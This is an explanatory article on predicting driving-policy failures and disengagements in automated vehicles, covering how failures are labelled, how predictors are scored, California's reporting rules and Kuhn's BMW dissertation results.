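# Predicting Driving-Policy Failures and Disengagements in Automated Vehicles

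## What counts as a driving failure and what it means to predict one

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system steers, accelerates and brakes for sustained periods. The driving policy is the part of that system, learned or programmed, that decides how the vehicle moves. Every driving policy sometimes makes mistakes, such as overlooking a cyclist, braking late, or planning a path across a kerb. A failure predictor, which many papers call a runtime monitor, is a model that monitors driving and scores the risk that the policy will soon fail, usually within the next few seconds. It should warn early enough for a person to take the wheel or for the vehicle to stop safely. It can go wrong by giving no warning before a crash or by interrupting a trip that would have ended well.

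In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation written at the Technical University of Munich and the carmaker BMW, Kuhn (2022) assumed that any driving system will make mistakes, however carefully engineers design it. A system that cannot find the right decision may still show signs that its current decision is wrong, and a second model can learn to recognize those signs from earlier failures.

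### What drives, and who must react

A modular stack divides driving among separate programs. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested its predictor on a typical one, Baidu's open-source Apollo. Apollo's perception module detects nearby vehicles and pedestrians, the prediction module estimates where they will go, the planning module computes a trajectory, and the control module turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. A failure predictor can read the messages these modules exchange.

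An end-to-end planner replaces this chain with a jointly trained neural network that turns sensor input into a planned trajectory or control commands. Kuhn notes that engineers find it harder to trace a failure to its source in a single network. This contrast is now less sharp, because some end-to-end planners keep separate internal representations of other road users, the vehicle itself and the map, which a predictor can also read. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied three such planners (UniAD, VAD and DriveTransformer) in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

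Who has to act on a warning depends on the level of automation. The prevailing scheme, SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles that a system's design assigns to the human and the machine. At Levels 1 and 2, the system performs part of the driving task and the human remains the driver, even if they stop watching the road. At Level 3, the system performs the whole task under set conditions, and the person in the seat need not watch the road but must take over on request. Some Level 3 vehicles can pull onto an empty hard shoulder by themselves, but they cannot guarantee a safe stop in every case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, a glossary entry based on the SAE standard. Within the places and conditions it was built for, a Level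 4 vehicle must work without relying on the person. If it cannot continue the trip, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop. Level 5 removes the limits on place and conditions.

The human may also be outside the vehicle. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) reported that the 2021 revision of the standard added terms for remote support, and regulators have begun to use them. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the motor vehicle department's new rules, aligns the legal definitions of remote driver and remote assistant with SAE's. An alarm may therefore go to an attentive driver, a passenger who is reading, or an operator in another building. It may also start a fallback instead of alerting a human. A fallback is the controller or procedure that takes over when the main policy looks unsafe. Each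 of these cases needs a different amount of warning.

### Four events under one name

Researchers use "failure" for at least four different kinds of event, and a predictor trained on one kind does not necessarily predict the others.

A crash is the most obvious driving failure. Cheng and colleagues count only crashes, so a simulated drive fails at the first moment of a collision involving the automated vehicle. Liang and colleagues use a wider set they call "hard failures", which also includes red-light violations, stop-sign violations and departures from the assigned route.

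A vehicle can also leave its lane or the road without hitting anything. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) counted a failure when the car's outline, moved along the planner's intended path, touched the road boundary at a moment when the human driver's car did not. The planner VAD failed this way in about 15% of the frames (time steps of a recording) they examined.

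A disengagement is the end of automated driving during a trip. The system may trigger it, or a human may judge the situation unsafe and take over without being asked. Kuhn trained predictors on disengagements from six months of BMW test drives. Disengagements are useful data because they happen on real roads, but many result from caution rather than error, which is partly why the California DMV dropped its disengagement reports in 2026.

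The remaining event is a plan that departs from what a human drove. It is used in open-loop tests, which replay recorded driving, so the policy's output does not change what happens next. Advani and colleagues ran VAD on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and counted a failure when the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human's over three seconds. A stricter variant counted a failure only when the plan was more than 1 metre to the side of the human's position at the end of the three seconds. At that point, 79.2% of the eligible plans were more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the human's position, while 31.5% were more than 1 metre to the side. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed and timing, and a plan to pull away a second later than the human did may be safe. Advani and colleagues treat even their collision and road-boundary measures as proxies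 for closed-loop results, where the policy's actions change the scene it then faces.

One of these events can also prevent another. A safety driver who brakes to avoid a crash causes a disengagement, and nobody can tell from the record alone whether the vehicle would have crashed otherwise.

Kuhn also distinguishes system-level failures, in which the vehicle as a whole can no longer drive safely, from component-level failures, such as a perception module misclassifying an object. Component-level failures often lead to system-level failures, but misclassifying an object far from the vehicle's path may have no effect on its driving.

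### Why driving policies fail

Kuhn describes three usual sources of component failure, one of which is an imperfect model. A network trained on separate pictures of cars and bicycles may misinterpret a bicycle strapped to the top of a car, even when the camera image is clear. More training examples or a better design would fix this. Researchers call uncertainty caused by an imperfect model epistemic uncertainty.

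Uncertainty can also come from ambiguous or corrupted input, and this kind is called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, raindrops on a lens can hide things that no model could recover from the image, so training on rainy images helps only up to a point.

The last source is out-of-distribution input, a situation unlike those in the policy's training data. Kuhn's example is an animal in front of a car trained on motorway data that contained no animals.

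These categories overlap, and the bicycle on the car could also count as an unfamiliar situation. Liang and colleagues stress that an unusual scene does not necessarily lead to failure, because a policy may handle an unusual scene well and an ordinary one badly. In support of this, Advani and colleagues found that a score for how unusual VAD's processed camera data looked predicted its planning failures no better than chance, or barely better.

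Small errors in a modular stack can grow as they pass from perception to prediction to planning, a problem that the threefold division does not capture well. The vehicle can then crash even though, as Cheng and colleagues point out, no single input or module looks abnormal. Broken hardware is a separate problem, which Kuhn leaves to the watchdog programs that already monitor it.

### From signals to an alarm

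A failure predictor repeatedly computes a score from recent signals during a drive, and the vehicle raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. Designs use different signals. Kuhn used sequences of camera images, planned trajectories, and basic vehicle data such as speed, steering angle and acceleration. Cheng and colleagues used the messages between Apollo's modules over the latest five frames, a quarter of a second of driving, while Liang and colleagues used the planner's internal representations at the current step. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, but it is not always a probability. For instance, Liang and colleagues give the rare dangerous moments extra weight in training, which tends to raise scores, so a score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of failure.

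To learn such a score, the model needs past moments with the right answer attached. Let T be the time of the failure and H the prediction horizon, the span of future time within which a failure counts. The label y of a moment t is then:

y(t) = 1 if 0 < T − t ≤ H, and y(t) = 0 otherwise.

A moment is labeled positive if the failure occurs within the next H seconds. Cheng and colleagues set H to 3 seconds, the upper end of the range of times before impact at which earlier studies considered an intervention effective. Liang and colleagues mostly use 2 seconds, and Kuhn predicted disengagements up to 7 seconds ahead. A longer horizon gives credit for earlier warnings, but it also labels some moments as dangerous before anything has gone wrong.

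In an invented example of this rule, a car drives itself through a town for one minute, and its predictor outputs one score per second, from second 0 to second 59. At second 60, the car hits a van pulling out of a side street. With H set to 3 seconds, the moments at seconds 57, 58 and 59 are positive, and the other 57 moments are negative. The alarm threshold is 0.7.

For most of the minute the score stays below 0.4. At seconds 20 and 21 the car squeezes past roadworks, and the score rises to 0.75 and then 0.80. The car raises an alarm, but nothing happens. At second 56 the front of the van appears and the score reaches 0.72, which raises another alarm. The score dips to 0.65 at second 57 as a parked lorry hides the van, then climbs to 0.85 and 0.95 in the last two seconds.

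### Counting right and wrong alarms

Sorting the sixty moments by label and by alarm gives four counts.

| | Crash within 3 seconds | No crash within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2 | 3 |
| No alarm | 1 | 54 |

Recall is the share of real failures that raise an alarm, here 2 of 3 positive moments (67%), with one miss. The false positive rate is the share of safe moments that raise an alarm, here 3 of 57 (5.3%). Precision is the share of alarms followed by a failure within the horizon, here 2 of 5 (40%). One of the three false alarms came at second 56, four seconds before the crash. It would have been useful to a passenger, but it counts as an error under the label rule because it came too early.

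All three figures change with the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a random failure case scores higher than a random safe case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented drive has 3 × 57 = 171 pairs of one dangerous and one safe moment, and the dangerous moment scores higher in 168 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. Precision is still only 40% because safe moments are so much more common than dangerous ones that a few false alarms outnumber the correct ones.

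Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of, so it depends on which alarm one counts. Liang and colleagues use the earliest alarm inside a fixed window before the event and count a missed failure as zero in the average. With a three-second window, the invented drive has a lead time of 2 seconds. Counting the alarm at second 56 would make it 4 seconds. Cheng and colleagues report a median lead time of 4.2 seconds in their simulated motorway scenario, but their failure labels start only 3 seconds before the event, so at least half of those warnings began at moments labelled safe.

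Researchers can also count whole drives instead of moments. The invented drive then has a recall of 100%, since it contained one crash and at least one alarm. This measure is generous because an alarm counts no matter when in the drive it occurs. Cheng and colleagues also tried a set of safe-distance rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which raised an alarm in 3 of 25 motorway drives that ended in a collision. None of those alarms came within the three seconds before impact, so recall was 12% by drive and zero by moment.

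A predictor's score also depends on how failure is defined. Advani and colleagues gave a predictor the car's own motion, its route command and VAD's planned path, and trained it separately for each type of failure. Its AUROC was 0.924 for plans more than 2 metres from the human's, 0.818 for contact with the road boundary, and 0.703 for plans that passed within 1 metre of another road user. For plans whose final heading differed from the human's by more than 10 degrees, a predictor given only the route command reached 0.795, mostly by learning that such errors occur in turns. On strongly curved paths, every predictor they tried was close to chance.

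### Prediction, detection and forecasting

Detection concerns a failure that is already under way, such as a wheel across the lane marking, and in driving this can be too late. Kuhn cites simulator research in which people who had not been watching the road needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control. In the label formula, prediction differs from detection in whether T − t can be zero. Cheng and colleagues require it to be greater than zero, which excludes the collision itself. Liang and colleagues allow zero, so their predictor also learns from the frame in which the failure happens, although only alarms strictly before the event count towards their lead times.

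An alarm two seconds before a crash may come after the policy's mistake. Kuhn observes that a vehicle that crashes was probably driving unsafely for some time beforehand, and would place the failure at the moment when safe control ended. By that standard, some successful crash predictions are prompt detections of a bad decision the policy has already made. They are just as useful, provided that a person or system can still act.

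Forecasting a failure rate is different because it covers a vehicle or a fleet over months or years. For example, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) estimates that a policy with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ has a more than 3% probability of an accident after 9,100 hours of operation, slightly more than a year without pause. This is the model's least favourable case, in which the policy can fail in any hazardous state. A regulator could use this figure to decide whether to allow the vehicle on the road, but it doesn't show at which junctions the vehicle should brake. Short-term prediction can still affect the long-run forecast, because the model's failure rate covers the policy together with its safety monitor. A monitor that prevented more failures in the last few seconds would lower that rate.

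## How failures are recorded and labelled

The labels used to train a failure predictor can come from the vehicle's fault log, safety drivers who take the wheel, crashes in a simulator, or a comparison between the planned path and the path a human drove. Each source has its own errors, which a predictor trained on it tends to learn.

### Where the labels come from

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, divide disengagements into passive and active ones. In a passive disengagement, the vehicle's own subsystems detect a fault or a dangerous situation and end automated driving. Once a fleet is on the road, these labels take almost no work to collect, because the vehicle logs the time and the fault automatically. But they cover only problems the vehicle's monitors already detect. A predictor trained on them alone might give an earlier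 warning of a failing sensor, but it would have no examples of a policy steering towards an overlooked cyclist while every monitor indicates normal operation.

In an active disengagement, the safety driver takes over when the vehicle has not detected a problem. These takeovers include the failures for which a new predictor would be most useful. They are expensive to collect because they require a trained person in every vehicle and a great deal of driving. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning from robotaxi takeovers, cites an average of 47,000 km per disengagement in the United States. At that rate, collecting a thousand disengagements would take 47 million km of driving.

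A simulator needs no safety driver, so the policy can drive until it crashes, as Apollo did in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, and the log records both the outcome and its exact time. Engineers can also repeat or vary the crash without hurting anyone. However, simulation requires software development and computing, and the crashes are only as realistic as the simulated traffic. Zhou and colleagues describe a dilemma in reconstructing real events. Simulated road users that repeat recorded movements cannot react when the policy does something new, while those that follow behaviour models can react but will probably not repeat the odd manoeuvre that caused the original problem.

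The distance between the policy's trajectory and the human driver's is the easiest label to collect, because any recorded drive provides one for every frame, even when nothing goes wrong. However, it counts harmless differences in timing as failures and misses errors that build up over several seconds when the policy itself is driving.

### Why a takeover is a noisy label

After a takeover, no one can observe what the car would have done, so the label depends on the driver's judgement. Zhao and colleagues describe drivers who intervene needlessly because they doubt that the vehicle can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern, or because the ride is merely uncomfortable. They also describe drivers who fail to intervene in dangerous situations that neither the driver nor the vehicle recognizes, and that end well by luck. Company rules add more noise. If a company told its drivers to take over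 near every school, for example, its log would contain many takeovers near schools, whether or not the driving policy was about to fail.

Scoring a predictor against logged takeovers can distort the results. In an invented example, a fleet logs 100 takeovers by safety drivers, of which 60 prevented a failure and 40 were needless. Another 15 dangerous moments pass without a takeover. A perfect predictor would raise 75 alarms, one for each dangerous moment. Measured against the log, its recall would be 60%, because it would raise no alarms before the 40 needless takeovers. Its precision would be 80%, because 15 correct alarms would match no logged takeover. A predictor that was worse at detecting danger but also predicted needless takeovers could score higher.

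The time of the label is uncertain too. A driver needs a moment to notice a problem and react, so the takeover comes after the policy's mistake. If the prediction horizon is three seconds, the label rule marks a mistake made four seconds before the takeover as safe.

### Separating policy failures from casual takeovers

Zhou and colleagues try to work out after a takeover whether the policy was at fault and when the problem began. They start from a recording of the positions and movements of the vehicle and nearby road users in the seconds before the takeover. A generative model, trained on the traffic that the policy met in training, produces 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. The method fits a probability distribution to these positions and treats the road user's behaviour as out-of-distribution if the probability of its actual position is below 0.01%.

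The method searches the recording backwards from the takeover for each road user's first out-of-distribution moment. It treats the period from that moment to the takeover as the reason for the disengagement. If no road user did anything unfamiliar, the method classifies the takeover as casual and does not change the policy.

The team analysed 2,843 disengagements from tests in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The method classified 2,221 of 2,400 casual cases correctly (92.5%). Its accuracy was 99.7% when the team considered only road users within 20 metres. In another test, the perception system overlooked rubbish on the road, and a second planner simulated a driver stopping the car. The method correctly found no fault in the driving policy in 568 of 600 frames (94.7%).

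The 92.5% is weaker evidence than it looks because the 2,400 cases were frames of normal driving that the team assumed were casual takeovers. Real drivers probably intervene when something looks odd, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and then stopping, and these cases are the most likely to confuse the method. For actual policy failures, Zhou and colleagues show individual examples, including a pedestrian who unexpectedly speeds up and an overtaking car that cuts in, but give no detection rate.

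Their retraining experiments provide better evidence that the timing matters. The team retrained the policy in simulation on fewer than 5% of the cases and tested it on all of them. After retraining on plain replays of the recordings, the car collided in 45% of the cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road. When the team used the start times found by the method and let the other road users react after that point, collisions fell to zero and the car passed 82% of the cases. Randomly chosen start times reduced collisions to 12%, but the car got stuck in 39% of the cases. Starting at the takeover itself brought almost no improvement. A predictor trained on takeovers has the same problem, because the signs it should learn to detect may appear well before the logged event.

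Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) addressed the missing outcome more directly in *DTCCL*, using takeovers from automated buses. Buses run on fixed routes, so engineers can tune the maps and the perception system in advance, and many of the remaining disengagements come from the planner. These disengagements tend to cluster at places such as unprotected left turns and busy merges.

The onboard system logs a takeover when 30 consecutive automated frames are followed by 20 consecutive manual ones. This rule discards accidental switches, but also corrections that last fewer than 20 frames. Yang and colleagues mark the last manual frame as the moment of takeover, but predicting takeovers would require marking the first.

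They then replayed the events in simulation with the original policy in control, and kept 756 in which the planner consistently failed. This is about as close as anyone can get to observing what the bus would have done, but the result still depends on the simulated traffic. If the other road users follow their recorded tracks, they are reacting to the bus as a human drove it after taking over, so a collision in the replay might never have happened on the road.

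One of the bus cases also shows a gap in Zhou and colleagues' method. The perception system correctly detected a red light, but the planner still produced a path through the junction. If all the other road users were behaving normally, the method would find no unfamiliar behaviour and would classify the takeover as casual.

To get more out of 756 events, Yang and colleagues create variants of the moments before each takeover. They make safe variants by slightly changing the position, heading or speed of the bus without causing a collision, or by removing road users who do not affect it. They make unsafe variants by, for example, inserting a slow vehicle ahead or pushing the bus into a collision. Training then makes the network's internal representation of the original scene more like the safe variant and less like the unsafe one. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the similarities to the safe and unsafe variants,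 and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences, the loss is:

L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ))]

The loss is small when s⁺ is much larger than s⁻. The policy also learns from the human driver's actions, but only in the original scenes and the safe variants, because those actions no longer fit a scene with a new hazard.

On more than 2,500 simulated scenarios from past takeovers, the original policy had an overall driving score of 44.56. Retraining directly on the takeovers raised it to 51.53, adding only the safe variants gave 51.23, and the full method reached 69.66. The abstract gives the full method's improvement over direct retraining as 48.6%, while the results section gives the same figure as its improvement over the original policy. Neither matches the published scores, which work out to a gain of 35% over direct retraining and 56% over the original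 policy. The gain is large either way, but every test scenario came from a past takeover, so it may not carry over to ordinary driving.

Both studies improve a driving policy rather than predict failures. Their filters could still clean the labels for a failure predictor if its developers have the full recordings and a simulator that can run the same policy.

### What the disengagement rate measures

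Many readers of disengagement data want a simpler number, the rate per mile. In an earlier conference paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of public disengagement data from Waymo, the robotaxi company. These models treat software failures as random events and extrapolate the trend in their frequency. Failures usually become less frequent as developers fix faults. The team compared its forecasts with the disengagements that followed and used the errors of past forecasts to correct later ones. They consider this approach a powerful tool for forecasting disengagements and planning road tests.

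In the 2020 paper they argue that even an accurate forecast of this kind should not decide whether a vehicle is safe enough. Part of their reasoning fits in a short formula. Let h be the number of dangerous situations per mile, c the share of them in which the vehicle or the driver ends automated driving, and u the number of needless disengagements per mile. The disengagement rate is then:

d = h × c + u

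The rate d falls if a better policy lowers h. It also falls if drivers become less nervous, which lowers u, or less attentive, which lowers c. Zhao and colleagues expect a better policy to make drivers more trusting and less aware of the situation, so h and c may well fall together. A company that wants a better figure can also reduce d without making its vehicles safer.

They also object that a falling failure rate over many software versions does not mean each version is better than the last, and one bad update can sharply increase the rate. The forecast that matters for safety is the one made just after the latest update, but the model has no data on that version until its first failure.

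Zhao and colleagues leave open the possibility of using a forecast as the starting belief in a separate statistical safety assessment. Analysts would have to remove the needless disengagements from the log and add the dangerous situations that everyone missed. They would also have to show that the model's most confident forecasts had usually been right, which researchers have rarely checked.

### What companies must report

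California has been the main public source of disengagement data since 2014. The latest yearly reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when vehicles with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on public roads, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). SCVNews reported a total of 4,498,066 miles for the previous year, including 552,895 driven autonomously without a safety driver. The reports leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and systems below Level 3. They also leave out vehicles operating under a deployment permit, so a company's mature commercial service may not appear at all.

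The department warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, but people still use them to judge companies. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, criticized Uber's robotaxi plans and pointed out that Uber's partner Nuro had dropped from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers could each have caused the drop, and the two averages alone are not enough to tell which.

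On 28 April 2026 California approved the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which replace disengagement reports with reports of other events. The DMV concluded that the old reports, which included precautionary takeovers, gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies had lobbied for the change, arguing that other measures are more directly connected with safety.

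Companies that test with a driver must now report takeovers made in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The new definition excludes many needless takeovers from the reports, but it may also exclude some useful ones. It is unclear whether a company would call it a malfunction when software runs exactly as designed and still chooses a dangerous path, and developers need examples of such cases to build a failure predictor.

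The California DMV's adopted text requires monthly reports with the date, time, coordinates and cause of each failure. Companies must report a failure even if their simulations predict that nothing would have happened. Yang and colleagues used simulation to discard such cases. That is reasonable for training data, but if a regulator allowed it, which failures were made public would depend on each company's simulator.

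Two of the other reports cover events that do not depend on a safety driver's judgement:

| Event | What triggers a report | Details in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilization | A driverless test vehicle stops and needs manual intervention | Minutes stopped, how it was moved, whether it stood on rail tracks or blocked emergency services |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds that cuts speed by 3 m/s or more, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher | Type of object, its distance and closing speed, peak braking rate |

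The braking rule has the advantage of a fixed physical threshold, but hard braking is sometimes the correct response to another driver's mistake. The reporting requirements for failures, immobilizations, mileage and braking begin 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day of approval.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also collects crash reports under its Standing General Order 2021-01. California requires test permit holders to submit the full federal report for every such crash in the state, following the June 2025 version of the order, and will continue to do so even if the federal government rescinds the order. Crash reports record real harm, but they omit every failure in which a driver prevented a crash. NHTSA's public dashboard does not adjust its results for exposure,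 such as miles driven, according to Safe Self Drive's blog digest *The AV Monthly Supercut* (2026). A large fleet can therefore show more crashes than a small one even if its vehicles are safer.

None of these tables can be used to train a moment-by-moment predictor, because they leave out the vehicle's signals and the safe moments. At an assumed average of 25 mph, 9 million miles is 360,000 hours, or about 1.3 billion seconds, of driving. A yearly table describes the few seconds in which somebody took over and records the rest only as a mileage total. Monthly reports with exact coordinates could help show which junctions cause trouble, but they contain no camera images or planned paths.

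California requires test vehicles to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies must keep it for three years. The state may also request up to 30 seconds of data from before a system failure. The routine reports do not include these recordings, so researchers who want to train a predictor on real disengagements need a company's private logs, like those from the BMW test drives that Kuhn used.

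## Predictors trained on disengagement logs

Kuhn calls his method introspection because the predictor learns from past failures of the system it monitors. The predictor uses no information about how the driving software reaches its decisions.

### The BMW recordings

The six months of test drives took place on city streets and highways near Munich, in sun, rain, fog and snow. BMW's development vehicles drove in a prototype automated mode with a safety driver at the wheel. Kuhn extracted 2,549 disengagements from terabytes of data and kept the ten seconds before each one. The car's safety system triggered some of the disengagements, and the driver triggered the others. For comparison, he drew the same number of ten-second sequences at random from recordings without a disengagement. The two sets total a little over 14 hours of driving.

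The simplest version of the predictor uses five variables: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and angular speed (how fast the car is turning). The car recorded them ten times a second, so each sequence contains 100 sets of five numbers. Kuhn cut the sequences into short overlapping windows, each starting a tenth of a second after the previous one. He gave every window the label of its sequence, so a window from a sequence that ended in a disengagement counts as a failure even if the disengagement was still seven seconds away. He used 80% of the sequences for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, which left 255 test sequences of each kind.

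Each window is three seconds long, so the first prediction comes three seconds into a sequence, seven seconds before the disengagement. The "seven seconds" cited in every report of this work is therefore the earliest point the experiment could test, and nobody measured when the score began to rise.

Kuhn mostly reports accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. Half of his test sequences end in a disengagement, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate. Disengagements are rare on the road, so a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct there.

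### Predicting from the car's motion

The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. Kuhn used long short-term memory (LSTM), a common type designed to retain information over longer sequences. Two LSTM layers of 40 units each process the window forwards and backwards, and three ordinary layers turn the result into a score between 0 and 1. The network has only about 20,000 parameters and takes 3.8 milliseconds per prediction.

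The raw score is jumpy, because an uneven road can briefly move the steering. Kuhn therefore smoothed it with a moving-average filter. With three-second windows, the filtered score at step t is the mean of the latest 30 raw scores s:

S(t) = [s(t) + s(t − 1) + … + s(t − 29)] / 30

At the start of a sequence, the filter averages the scores available so far. Smoothing removes isolated false alarms but also delays correct alarms. If the raw score jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, the average would take about a second and a half to pass 0.5.

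After filtering, accuracy was 69.5% with one-second windows, 70.1% with two seconds, 78.2% with three, 73.3% with four and 74.2% with five. The isolated peak at three seconds may be partly luck, because Kuhn trained the network once for each length and compared the lengths on the test sequences. He used three-second windows in all later experiments.

The three-second version had an AUROC of 0.846. Kuhn considered a missed failure more dangerous than a false alarm and lowered the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.45. Recall was then 80.0%. Together, that recall and the overall accuracy of 78.2% imply a false positive rate of about 24%.

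He also retrained the network five times, leaving out one variable each time. Accuracy fell by 4.3% without angular speed, 4.1% without speed, 4.1% without steering angle, 3.7% without sideways acceleration and 2.7% without forward acceleration. Kuhn concludes that the predictor needs all five. But the losses are hard to compare because the variables overlap. In a steady turn, for example, sideways acceleration is speed multiplied by angular speed, so the network can partly reconstruct a missing variable from the others. Training on each variable alone would show more clearly how informative each one is.

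### What the motion looks like before a disengagement

On average, the cars drove noticeably faster in the uneventful sequences than in those that ended in a disengagement. They began to slow down about six seconds before a disengagement and braked hardest at the moment it happened. Their angular speed was also more erratic in the sequences before disengagements, and these sequences contained the sharpest left turns. This is consistent with the risk of turning left at a junction in Germany, which usually means crossing oncoming traffic.

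The network's mistakes suggest that it relied heavily on speed and associated slow driving with disengagements. In the uneventful sequences it classified correctly, cars were driving almost twice as fast as in its false alarms. The disengagements it missed happened at speeds more than 50% higher than the ones it caught.

Left turns were more common before disengagements, but the network also made most of its errors during them, both false alarms and misses. Kuhn took this as a sign that the car's motion alone provides too little information about what is happening during a left turn, so he turned to camera data.

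### Adding camera images and planned trajectories

Kuhn compressed three seconds of footage into one image to avoid processing whole videos. He took the current frame and the frames from one, two and three seconds earlier, converted them to greyscale and subtracted each frame from the one after it. He then used the three difference images as the colour channels of the final image. A distant horizon mostly disappears from such an image, and a car cutting in from the side stands out.

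Because the input is now an ordinary picture, he could start from networks already trained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs, and retrain only their last layers. This helps when a fleet has produced just a few thousand failures, which a large network could memorize. ResNet50 was the best of the four networks he tried, with an accuracy of 83.6% and an AUROC of 0.917. It recognized more than 82% of the disengagements seven seconds ahead.

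Even with camera images, the predictor still depended partly on speed. The faster a car drives, the more consecutive frames differ, and Kuhn suggests that ResNet50 learned how large these differences usually are in each kind of sequence. In the failures it recognized, the car was again driving much more slowly on average than in the uneventful sequences it recognized.

The next version uses the car's plans. Ten times a second, the BMW software plans 30 points for the car to reach over the next three seconds. When the software cannot settle on a manoeuvre, successive plans may conflict while the car is still driving straight ahead. In one of Kuhn's examples, the car repeatedly planned to change to the left lane, with a sharper turn each time, but stayed on the right. The last plan was to stop, and the safety driver took over.

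Some of the earlier recordings did not include planned trajectories, so Kuhn added another month of driving and obtained 2,624 disengagements. He measured the curvature of a plan by the average angle between its successive segments. This angle stayed at about 25 degrees in uneventful driving but exceeded 45 degrees in the last four seconds before a disengagement. The plans were also shorter in sequences that ended in a disengagement, averaging 30.9 metres compared with 34.2 metres in the others.

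A simple classifier that received only the curvature and length of the current plan reached an AUROC of 0.719, and an LSTM that received the same two numbers over three seconds reached 0.779. An LSTM given the planned points themselves reached 0.872, compared with 0.852 for the motion-only predictor retrained on the new data. The conference paper on this version, *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, reports a gain of more than 3% over earlier methods with similarly compact inputs, while the dissertation reports 2%. The gain is small either way. The plans gave better predictions more than three seconds ahead, while the car's motion gave slightly better ones within three seconds, when the contradictions in the plans had begun to affect how the car moved.

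Finally, Kuhn combined the versions by averaging their scores with equal weights and smoothing the result. He avoided training one large network on all the inputs at once because it might have learned to rely on the camera and ignore the rest. Choosing the weights with a separate classifier brought no significant gain. The results on the 2,624 disengagements and as many uneventful sequences were:

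| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Camera | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| Motion and trajectories | 81.1% | 0.883 | 9.7 ms |
| Motion and camera | 88.2% | 0.953 | 63.3 ms |
| Camera and trajectories | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

Most of the benefit comes from combining the camera with one other input. Adding the car's motion to the camera and the plans raises accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points and doesn't improve the AUROC. With about 260 test sequences of each kind, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

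### Why the press reported 85% and the dissertation 89%

The press figure comes from an earlier version of the predictor, which combined motion data and camera images but did not use planned trajectories. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) reported an accuracy of more than 85% seven seconds ahead, at a false positive rate of 20%. TUM's press release, *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021), repeated the 85% and the seven seconds but left out the false positive rate.

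The dissertation's 89.1% is for the version with all three inputs, averaged over every time step, including the last seconds before the disengagement. Seven seconds before a disengagement, the same version recognized just over 86% of cases, with a false positive rate below 15%. The improvement from the article to the dissertation is therefore mostly fewer false alarms. Its exact size is hard to measure because the term "accuracy" is used loosely in the texts. Kuhn calls the 86% an accuracy in one place and a share of detected failures in another.

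In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) described a still earlier version that reached more than 80% seven seconds ahead. They used three months of BMW data and included the number of objects the car had detected alongside the motion variables.

In the press release, Eckehard Steinbach, who supervised the work, said its big advantage was that "we completely ignore what the car thinks". The later version gave up some of that advantage by using planned trajectories, which directly record what the driving software plans to do. But these trajectories provided information that the car's movements did not yet contain.

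### Foresight or recognition of hard places

A predictor can do well in this kind of test just by recognizing the places where disengagements are common. Suppose 80% of disengagements but only 15% of ordinary driving happen at busy junctions. A predictor that raised an alarm only at busy junctions, and at every one, would have a recall of 80%, a false positive rate of 15% and, with equal numbers of both kinds of sequence, an accuracy of 82.5%, which is close to the camera version's result. But it would give the same score to two passes by the same car through the same junction, even if the driver had to take over in only one of them.

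Several findings suggest that the BMW predictor worked partly like this. Kuhn and colleagues wrote in the 2020 article that the camera version detects generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds ahead. In sequences before disengagements, heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the network highlighted traffic lights, cars ahead and, in one case, a crane at a construction site. A crane is a good sign of roadworks, though it cannot itself make a driving policy fail in the next seven seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 100 metres in seven seconds, and the pedestrian or vehicle that will cause the problem may not yet be in view. Kuhn accepts that some failures depend on effectively random events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, for which the surroundings give only a general indication of risk.

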